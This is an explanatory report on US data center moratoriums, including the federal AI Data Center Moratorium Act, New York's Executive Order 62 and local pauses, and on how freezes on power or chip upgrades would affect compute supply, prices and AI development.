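# Data center moratoriums and their effect on compute prices, efficiency and AI model development

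## Data centers, compute and the case for a pause

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal stop on permitting, building or expanding data centers, which house computers and their power supply, cooling and network links. Some moratoriums end on a fixed date, while others last until lawmakers pass certain rules. They have spread quickly in the United States. By July 2026, at least 100 localities had approved one and at least 15 states had considered one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

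Most data center moratoriums respond to the construction boom driven by artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies need data centers to develop their models and run them for customers, and the computing power they use for this is called compute. A law that stops construction therefore also limits how much compute the industry can have, whatever the law's purpose. How severe that limit is depends on what the data centers contain and how companies use them.

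### Inside the buildings

The most important machines in an AI data center are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Operators stack them in cabinets called racks. A standard rack from Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

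Fans cannot remove that much heat. Operators instead pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, move the heat into water, and release that heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages. The plans for one site that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them.

Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion buys computing hardware. A moratorium acts on the other third, which covers the land, the building, and the electrical and cooling equipment. But the chips can't run without a building and a power connection.

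### Megawatts and chips

A data center's size is usually measured by its power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A site drawing one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a million US homes. Laws that define very large or "hyperscale" facilities also use power, with thresholds such as 20 or 50 megawatts.

A data center's power can mean either IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, or total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. By default, Epoch AI assumes that total facility power is about 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2, a site built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 946 megawatts of IT power as of November. At the 1.4 ratio, it would need roughly 1,320 megawatts in all,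 compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Only one tracked site is larger, the New Carlisle campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI bases its site estimates partly on satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates are of capacity, and a site may draw much less power at a given hour.

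The amount of compute a megawatt supports depends on the chips it powers. Compute is commonly measured against the H100, an older Nvidia GPU. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power, including its share of the surrounding equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times the work. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s that do the work of some 1,210 H100s. Because the newer chips provide about three-quarters more compute from the same electricity, a freeze on megawatts limits compute less than it appears to, at least while owners still have old chips to replace.

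AI companies often state their compute as power. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If a company planned to triple its capacity every year, holding it at its present level for just twelve months would leave it with a third of what it had planned.

### GPU-hours and what they buy

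Companies rent compute by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes market indexes of GPU rental prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* defines them in US dollars per GPU-hour, separately for each type of chip.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the time from the start of training to the evaluation of one fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters, at about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. That is nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours, which costs $2.75 million at $2 an hour.

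For the largest models, outsiders usually start from the number of calculations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a conversion that amounts to this:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600}$$

According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), recent frontier training takes around $10^{26}$ operations. An H100-class chip peaks at about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At 25% utilization, meaning the chip achieves a quarter of its peak speed in practice, the run takes about 112 million GPU-hours. That is 47 days on 100,000 chips, which would need around 145 megawatts of IT power, and about $225 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If the hourly price doubles, so does the cost of the run, unless the developer can use fewer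 operations or reduce idle time.

Training, in this sense, means the final run that produces a released model. That run gets the attention, but it is a small part of the work. Developers first run small-scale trials, test data mixtures, and train models that fail or are never released. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted every GPU-hour behind the whole Olmo 3 family, except those spent generating training data on a separate supercomputer. Of the 8.34 million GPU-hours they counted, 82% went to development rather than the final runs, up from about half in the team's earlier work. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing number of stages in the process, each of which needs its own trial and error.

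The pattern seems to hold for commercial companies, though the evidence is thinner. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap between the two is probably smaller when measured in operations instead of dollars. Still, a laboratory short of compute would have to test fewer ideas as well as reduce the size of its next model.

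Inference means running finished models for users. A single chatbot answer takes roughly 100 trillion operations, which is trivial compared with a training run, but the total becomes significant when a billion people use chatbots. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, about $4.1 billion of that went to training and research, which leaves about $2.7 billion for inference.

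Training models and serving customers compete for the same machines. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer demand to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The two uses have also become more alike technically. Developers now train "reasoning" models by having them write out many long attempts at a problem and rewarding the successful ones. Morrison and colleagues found that producing those attempts took 87% of the energy used in the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model's own final training stages. That work is computationally the same as serving customers, so it would be hard to write a construction law that held back training without also affecting chatbots.

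### Who wants a pause

The best-known proposal is the federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D-N.Y.) announced in March 2026. Its sponsors openly want to slow AI itself. The purpose is "to give democracy a chance to catch up," according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Sanders's office. The release lists unsafe products, lost jobs, the concentration of gains among technology owners, and the future of humanity alongside electricity prices and environmental damage.

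Many other supporters put local grievances first. The campaign group Food & Water Watch, which wants a national halt, hosted a press conference at the Capitol on November 17, 2026, where Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of energy costs, a strained grid and dirty air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026). Land use is another complaint. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres.

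It is unclear how much data centers have contributed to higher electricity bills. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower retail prices, presumably because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. However, an independent market monitor said data centers caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices across mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. Data centers' water use is a small problem nationally, since US farms used about 2,000 times as much water in 2023 as data centers used directly, but it can still be a problem in dry counties.

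The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology companies, makes the more procedural argument that a moratorium gives towns, states and utility commissions time to write rules. The institute supports local bans and pauses, but its *Bans and Moratoriums* also recommends state and federal moratoriums, because customers across a whole utility region can end up paying for one town's data center. It recommends that any federal law leave stricter state and local rules in place.

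Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, treats a halt more as a threat. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reported in July that he wanted construction stopped unless guardrails were put on the technology, and that he was preparing to act if Democrats won the House, which they have since done.

### Who opposes one

Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that the committee's current chairman, Republican Brett Guthrie, still firmly opposes a pause. The Trump administration has pushed for more construction. AI companies warn that the United States could lose its lead over China if it runs short of energy, and Brookings reports that fear of losing that lead has kept members of both parties from supporting the Sanders bill.

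The sponsors' partial answer is that their bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. They also point out that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would favor slowing down if others did too. This answer works only to the extent that other countries depend on American hardware or agree to similar limits.

The Brookings commentary opposes a pause for a different reason. It takes residents' complaints seriously but argues that a pause does nothing by itself, because demand for computing power will remain when it ends and projects already under way will continue in the meantime. It favors disclosure requirements, agreements that guarantee benefits to host communities, and protection for electricity customers.

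Some on the left also oppose moratoriums. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* accepts that successful moratoriums would deprive AI of energy, but calls them a terrible idea because they would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to prevent.

### From a freeze to slower development

All of these positions depend on a chain of cause and effect in which any step can fail. A freeze removes capacity, the lost capacity raises the price of compute, and higher prices push companies to build elsewhere, use compute more efficiently, or develop models more slowly.

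A moratorium removes capacity only if somebody would otherwise have built it there during that period. Refusing a permit also doesn't reduce the supply of compute until the data center would have come online. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked, going from the start of construction to one gigawatt took between 1 and 3.6 years.

Whether the gap moves prices depends on how tight the market is. One informal estimate, summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that the world's capacity to serve AI output is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand is growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, but if it is close to right, compute was getting scarce even without a moratorium. A shortage could mean higher bills for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. Google DeepMind receives an allocation from its parent company and might be given fewer chips instead.

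Building elsewhere is technically easy for most AI work. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer, so users would hardly notice a move. The AI Now Institute cites an xAI project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi. On efficiency, Epoch AI notes that laboratories with less compute find it harder to run experiments, train large models and serve many users, but that some, such as China's DeepSeek, have come close to the leaders with a fraction of the training compute.

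Relocation and efficiency gains can offset the effect of a freeze. If a freeze blocks 10 gigawatts and developers build 4 of them elsewhere, the relocation rate is 40% and the net loss is 6 gigawatts. Suppose this leaves one laboratory with 20% less compute than it had planned. If the shortage leads its researchers to methods that need 20% less compute for the same result, beyond the savings they would have found anyway, the laboratory can still produce the models it planned on schedule. If the additional savings are smaller, its models will arrive later or be less capable.

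People on opposite sides often agree about an effect of a moratorium but disagree about whether it is good. Sanders and the AI companies both expect less construction to slow AI, which Sanders wants and the companies consider a danger. The AI Now Institute warns that local bans can push projects into neighboring areas and concludes that a national moratorium should back them up. An opponent can use the same warning to argue that a national moratorium would push projects abroad. Sanders and Brookings disagree at least partly about the facts, since a pause that leaves demand and existing projects untouched may not slow AI much.

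## What the moratorium proposals would stop, and for how long

American moratoriums range from a four-month pause on applications in an Iowa city to a federal bill that would halt construction nationwide with no end date. Congress has not passed the bill. The measures in force mostly stop officials from processing new applications, so projects already under construction can continue.

### Which data centers the federal bill covers

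Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), H.R. 9442, in June. The two bills have the same operative wording.

The bill counts a site as an "artificial intelligence data center" if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers sites used to develop or operate AI models "at scale." The second covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and that either use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Twenty kilowatts is about twice what an ordinary rack draws but far less than a standard Nvidia AI rack needs. A 20-megawatt site could run about 10,000 H100s.

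The bill treats adjoining or "otherwise connected" sites as one data center if one company, or a group of companies under common control, owns or operates them. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a campus into smaller buildings.

The definition is unclear because the bill sets no number for "at scale." The Olmo 3 training run needed around 1.5 megawatts of IT power, while a frontier run needs about 145. The bill doesn't set where between them "scale" begins or require any agency to write a rule that does. The 20-megawatt threshold applies only to the other definition, so a five-megawatt site that serves a popular chatbot could be covered.

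A new 60-megawatt cloud data center that mostly stores files and hosts websites would meet neither definition if it had ordinary air-cooled racks and ran no AI, so its owner could build it. But on a literal reading, wiring one rack for 20 kilowatts would bring the whole site under the moratorium, even if that rack only ran weather simulations. Liquid cooling would have the same effect. If all the racks were ordinary but some customers used the site to run AI models, whether the moratorium covered it would again depend on the meaning of "at scale".

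So the definition can cover data centers that have little to do with AI. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The warning has some basis in the bill's text, though companies could still build low-density sites for ordinary internet services. The bill has no exemption for hospitals, universities or government agencies.

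Physical criteria make the definition easier to enforce, because outsiders can check a building's power supply and cooling much more easily than they can find out what its computers are doing. But a purely physical definition would encourage companies to design around it. Using both physical and use-based criteria makes evasion harder but also brings in more facilities that the moratorium isn't aimed at.

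### Half-built sites and old chips

Once the bill became law, "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers could not "commence or proceed." The word "proceed" means crews would have to stop work on half-built sites. Many construction laws exempt (or "grandfather") projects that already exist or have permits, but this bill does not.

The moratorium would probably also prevent a company from filling a finished building with chips. The definition of a data center includes equipment "such as server racks," so installing racks seems to count as part of constructing one. If that reading is right, a campus with two halls running and six standing empty could not start using the other six.

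The ban on "upgrading" is harder to interpret, because the bill doesn't define the word. Suppose an operator replaces the H100s in an existing hall with newer GB200s that use the same amount of power. The building gets no larger, but the hall can now do about three-quarters more computing, so in ordinary English it has been upgraded. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one would more likely count as a repair.

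The sponsors' descriptions of the bill are narrower than its text. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes a ban on new data centers and on the "expansion" of existing ones, which would seem to allow the chip swap. A summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), refers to the construction or upgrading of "all new" projects and leaves out existing sites. The bill's official title also mentions only the construction of new data centers.

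A company could cite all of this in court, but courts usually start with the operative clause, which expressly includes existing sites. Read literally, the clause would also stop an operator from replacing diesel generators with cleaner ones or installing cooling that uses less water, since both are equipment upgrades. That can't be what the sponsors want. Defining "upgrading" in one sentence, by either power or computing capacity, would fix the problem, though the choice of measure would greatly change how much compute the freeze removes.

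To enforce the bill, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines. It requires public quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and other matters. The bill's ban on hardware exports would start the same day as the freeze.

### How the federal freeze would end

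The bill has no end date. The moratorium would last until Congress enacted one or more laws that met three sets of conditions:

- The federal government reviews AI products and approves them before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
- Data centers built or upgraded afterwards do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They create union jobs and receive no government subsidy, and affected communities can reject them.

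One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Otherwise, it would continue even if Congress had met every other condition.

Some of the conditions are nearly impossible to guarantee. No law can "ensure" that AI displaces nobody, and almost any large new user of electricity adds to emissions while the grid still burns gas and coal. But Congress would decide whether it had done enough to meet the conditions, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The list is best understood as what the sponsors want in exchange for ending the moratorium.

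The main obstacle to resuming construction under the bill would be the need for Congress to pass another law. A minority able to block legislation could therefore keep the freeze going for years.

Other supporters set fewer conditions. In the Office of Frank Pallone's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the congressman backs a halt until there is a way to ensure that data centers don't harm air or water or raise power bills. Those conditions don't cover product approval or jobs, so Congress could meet them with an energy and environment law alone. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, has proposed a moratorium in his state that would lift only for projects that meet conditions on bills, pollution and secrecy, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). His proposal is closer to a strict permit standard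 than to a freeze, because a developer could meet the conditions without waiting for a new law.

### New York's order and the bill behind it

New York became the first state with a moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order covers data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. It directs the state's environmental department to stop reviewing most applications to build or expand them that the department had not deemed complete by July 14.

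The order doesn't stop construction or affect local government permits. It also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. How officials interpret "research" could matter a great deal, since AI companies use much of their compute for it. Otherwise the order doesn't distinguish AI data centers from others, so a large cloud data center gets the same treatment as one that trains models. Operators could probably still replace chips in an existing hall unless they also needed a new state environmental permit, for example for more backup generators.

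The pause lasts up to a year, according to the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). During that time the state is preparing a general environmental impact statement, which agencies will use to assess individual projects. New York is also considering a grid improvement fund that applicants would pay into up front, and Hochul has a separate plan to make data centers pay more for electricity or supply their own. Building there may therefore cost more even after the pause ends.

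The state legislature had already passed a moratorium in June. Dalban (2026) described it in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* as a 12-month freeze on data center permits, which is broader than the order's hold on incomplete state environmental applications. Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that Hochul chose to act alone instead of signing it. An executive order is easier to change than a law because a governor can amend or withdraw it without the legislature.

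The bill was still awaiting action at the start of September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). On December 2 it was on its way to the governor's desk, and supporters rallied to urge Hochul to sign it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that lawmakers consider the existing order too weak.

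Maine nearly became the first state to enact a data center moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have paused data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill in Jay.

Texas followed New York with a pause on August 3, pending a state audit. The Texas pause could matter more than New York's order because Texas, home to OpenAI's Abilene campus, is one of the main places where AI companies are building.

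### Cities and counties

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban by October 7, 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Later that month SemiAnalysis counted more than 300 local moratoriums. The two counts probably differ in what they include, such as permanent bans, but both are far above Brookings' July figure of at least 100. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

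The terms vary a lot. Edmond, Oklahoma, has stopped accepting applications for rezoning and building permits to build, expand or operate a data center. On November 9 its council extended the pause to June 30, 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The Memphis council rejected an 18-month pause in a 6–6 vote, then passed a 135-day pause 7–5. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August and was still arguing about permanent rules in November. A Maryland county chose a two-year pause.

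The main proposals and measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Size threshold | What it freezes | Exemptions | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling; none for sites used for AI "at scale" | Construction and upgrading, including work under way | None | No end date | New laws, one of which expressly ends the moratorium |
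| New York Executive Order 62 | 50 MW | Review of state environmental permits | Complete applications; local permits; manufacturing, research, education and medical uses | Up to a year | State impact statement, within the one-year limit |
| Maine L.D. 307 (vetoed) | 20 MW | New large data centers | None for the Jay project | To November 2027 | Fixed date |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | None stated | Rezoning and building-permit applications | None stated | To June 30, 2027 | Fixed date, which the council can extend |

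Many local moratoriums do not yet block any proposed project. Boise's council approved one for "mega data centers" on November 10, although the city had no applications for them. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that governments are increasingly acting before anyone proposes a project.

That helps to explain why hundreds of moratoriums have had a small direct effect. SemiAnalysis checked about 21 gigawatts of planned projects in areas with local moratoriums and found that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. In most cases the moratorium didn't cover the project's site, permit or timetable, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The analysis excludes the Texas pause. It also can't count projects that developers would have proposed without the moratoriums, so it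 probably understates the long-run effect.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The federal bill has made little formal progress. At the end of August, the House version had 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, and was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

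The November elections improved the bill's prospects, since Democrats won both chambers. Greenwood reports that voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers by November 4 and favored tighter control in 46 of them. On November 17, House Democrats and members-elect called for the Sanders bill to pass. The Times Republican reported that one of them was Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor and the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Pallone is the top Democrat on the committee that has the bill.

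Some Republicans also support moratoriums. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for one in November and urged fellow Republicans to act before they lost their majority. Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums. But economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition for making data centers accountable would not necessarily support halting construction.

Most of the bills competing with the moratorium proposals would let construction continue. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes two of them. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers of at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause. The GRID Act, which Hawley sponsors with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would keep new data centers of at least 20 megawatts off the grid, so developers would have to supply their own power. This would work much like a moratorium for a company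 that couldn't get turbines or other generators in time.

Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that a bill like Sanders's would probably return in the new Congress but its support was uncertain. President Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A national freeze in 2027 therefore looks unlikely unless many Republicans change their position.

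Most state legislatures will meet again early in 2027. Aton found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York, though that was before the elections. The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey have since chosen stricter rules for projects instead of a halt. Virginia's choice matters because it has more data centers than any other state. In Georgia, Warnock's proposal would need support from state officials, since a US senator cannot vote on state legislation.

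### The terms that decide the economic effect

A moratorium's effect probably depends most on the stage of a project at which it applies. Suppose a company has four projects in New York: a 100-megawatt site under construction, a second site with a complete application, a third with an incomplete application, and an old data hall due for new chips. The state's order holds up only the third. The federal bill would stop the first three, and also the fourth if "upgrading" includes replacing chips.

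The timing differs just as much. If the third site would have opened in 2029, a one-year hold on its application would not reduce the supply of compute until 2029, and the company may be able to make up some of the lost time. A ban on continuing construction would reduce supply as soon as the next building was due to open, perhaps within weeks.

Thresholds and cutoff dates affect how companies plan. A developer who can accept a smaller site may plan one of 49 megawatts in New York to stay under the threshold. Exempting complete applications can also set off a rush to file before a law takes effect, which New York avoided by making the cutoff the day of the order. Under the federal bill, a company could keep running every hall it finished before enactment, but would gain nothing from only filing or breaking ground early. A serious chance of passage might therefore speed up construction for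 a while.

A company's response also depends on whether it knows when the freeze will end. If the date is fixed, it can wait, keeping its land and its place in the queue for a grid connection. An open-ended freeze gives it more reason to cancel or to build in another country. By Epoch AI's figures, a data center costs about $14 billion per gigawatt, excluding the computing hardware. A company that had spent half of that on a one-gigawatt site when the federal bill took effect would have about $7 billion tied up in a project it couldn't finish, and would have to guess when Congress might let it resume.

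## How much computing capacity a freeze would remove

A two-year ban on adding power at American data centers would probably leave the country with less than half the compute it would otherwise have had. The local moratoriums now in force have removed very little by comparison. The effect of a freeze depends on whether operators can still replace old chips with new ones, how many projects are too far along to stop, and whether companies could have obtained the chips to fill the blocked buildings.

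### Power times performance per watt

The compute in a data center is its power multiplied by the work its chips do with that power:

$$C = P \times e$$

Here $P$ is IT power in megawatts and $e$ is performance per watt, which can be expressed in H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It has 946 megawatts of power, so it gets nearly 1,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than twice the number of actual H100s the same power would support. Colossus 2 has more compute than the New Carlisle campus despite having less power.

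Suppose $P$ grows by 50% a year and $e$ by 40%, and operators replace their whole fleet, so that after two years every chip is the newest kind. Power then rises by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 and performance per watt by 1.4² = 1.96.

| Rule for two years | Power | Performance per watt | Compute | Loss compared with no freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2.25× | 1.96× | 4.41× | – |
| No new power | 1× | 1.96× | 1.96× | 56% |
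| No new power and no chip replacement | 1× | 1× | 1× | 77% |

If a freeze capped only power, operators could still replace chips, and total compute would nearly double by the end of the freeze. An unrestricted fleet would reach that level in about 11 months, so the frozen fleet would end up 13 months behind. A freeze that also barred chip replacement would stop growth altogether. The federal bill doesn't define "upgrading", so its effect depends heavily on whether the term covers chip replacement.

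The 40% assumption fits recent data. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven months. Those rates imply that performance per watt at the largest sites grew by about 43% a year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI tripled its power in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold each year, which implies that its performance per watt grew by about 33% a year.

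The assumption that power grows 50% a year looks low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If performance per watt rose 40%, power must have grown by about 86%. At that pace, capacity would rise 6.8-fold in two years without a freeze, and a freeze on new power would remove 71% of that capacity instead of 56%.

Growth might not stay that fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may just reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

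### Why full renewal is an upper bound

New chips are expensive and hard to get, so operators do not replace their whole fleet every two years. Meta said in 2026 that it would keep some older data centers running longer than planned because it could not buy servers fast enough, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A hall designed for air-cooled 10-kilowatt racks also can't take Nvidia's 100-kilowatt racks without new cooling and wiring, which a strict freeze might forbid.

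Suppose operators replace only a quarter of the original fleet each year. Under a freeze on new power, half the fleet is still original after two years, a quarter is 1.4 times as efficient and a quarter is 1.96 times as efficient:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1.4 + 0.25 \times 1.96 = 1.34$$

Under the freeze, compute therefore grows by about a third, compared with 96% under full renewal. Without the freeze, the same slow replacement plus new buildings would multiply compute by 3.51. The freeze therefore removes 62% of the total, compared with 56% under full renewal. Slow replacement reduces compute in both cases, but by a larger proportion under the freeze, when replacement is the only source of growth.

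The example starts with a fleet of up-to-date chips, but real fleets include many older ones. An operator who replaces H100s with GB200s gains about 75% at once, so the first round of replacements could gain more than the example implies.

How much a watt can do also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI found that capacity for "agentic inference" (running AI agents through long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Running agents depends heavily on how fast chips move data through memory and to one another, and newer chips have improved at this as well as at arithmetic. A freeze that allowed chip replacement would therefore limit the use of agents less than the table suggests, while a ban on replacement would limit it more.

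### When the loss would begin

All these figures start from the day new power stops arriving, which comes much later under a permit freeze than under a construction halt.

Estimates of the delay vary because they are measured from different stages of a project. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, though the first buildings on a large site can open sooner. Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that tracks energy projects, gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months for sites above 50 megawatts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), reports that the whole process, from buying land to delivering a data center, can take more than four years.

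The next table assumes that a site opens two years after it gets its permit, that power would otherwise grow by 50% a year, and that nobody makes up lost time. Each freeze lasts for the whole of 2027, and power is indexed to 100 at the start of that year.

| Start of year | No freeze | Permits frozen in 2027 | All construction frozen in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2028 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
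| 2029 | 225 | 225 | 150 |
| 2030 | 338 | 225 | 225 |

By 2030, both freezes leave power a third below the planned level. The stop on construction reduces capacity throughout, while the permit freeze has no effect before 2029. Developers can also recover more easily from a permit freeze, because they have two years' notice of the gap and can finish designs and order equipment during the pause. When construction stops, crews may leave half-built sites.

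How much computing capacity a freeze would remove depends on its terms. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the present capacity of Colossus 2. A freeze on new permits in 2027 would probably not affect most of that capacity, but the federal bill would stop it.

### The size of the pipeline

There is no agreed count of the data centers planned or in development in the United States, mainly because announcing one costs little. Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 241 gigawatts of such projects at the end of 2025, up 159% in a year, but that only a third was under active development. Wood Mackenzie's Ben Hertz-Shargel expected that many of the other projects would never be built.

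Requests to connect to the grid total even more, over a terawatt nationally according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The Texas grid operator alone was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of that to be phantom data centers. Part of the reason is that developers often pursue several sites at once to see which gets permits and power first (Latitude Media, 2026).

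Much less capacity opens than is announced. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, a record. That figure is Sightline's worldwide count and probably misses some sites, but even twice as much would be a small fraction of the capacity announced.

The amount of "planned" capacity that a freeze covers is a poor guide to how much compute it would remove. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned US capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). If a third of that were under active development, as in Wood Mackenzie's count, about 64 gigawatts would be exposed. Those projects might still be built, and many would take years to open anyway.

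SemiAnalysis generally wants to see at least two of three signs that a project is real: control of the land, a definite source of power and approved permits. A permit freeze blocks the last of these, so a developer with land and power could keep a project viable through a short pause.

### Delayed or canceled

Sightline expected that 30–50% of the world's data center capacity due in 2026 would not be ready by the end of the year. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts worldwide, of which about 5 were under construction and 11 had only been announced. A widely repeated claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 has been delayed or canceled comes from an April Bloomberg article, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The article used Sightline's US figures, with about 12 gigawatts due and 5 under construction. Other outlets then reported the delays as cancellations, although Sightline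 had found only nine canceled projects in all, according to Latitude Media.

In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed its figures to a firm called Currence. The number of sites, the total capacity and the amount under construction all match Sightline's February figures, so this shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

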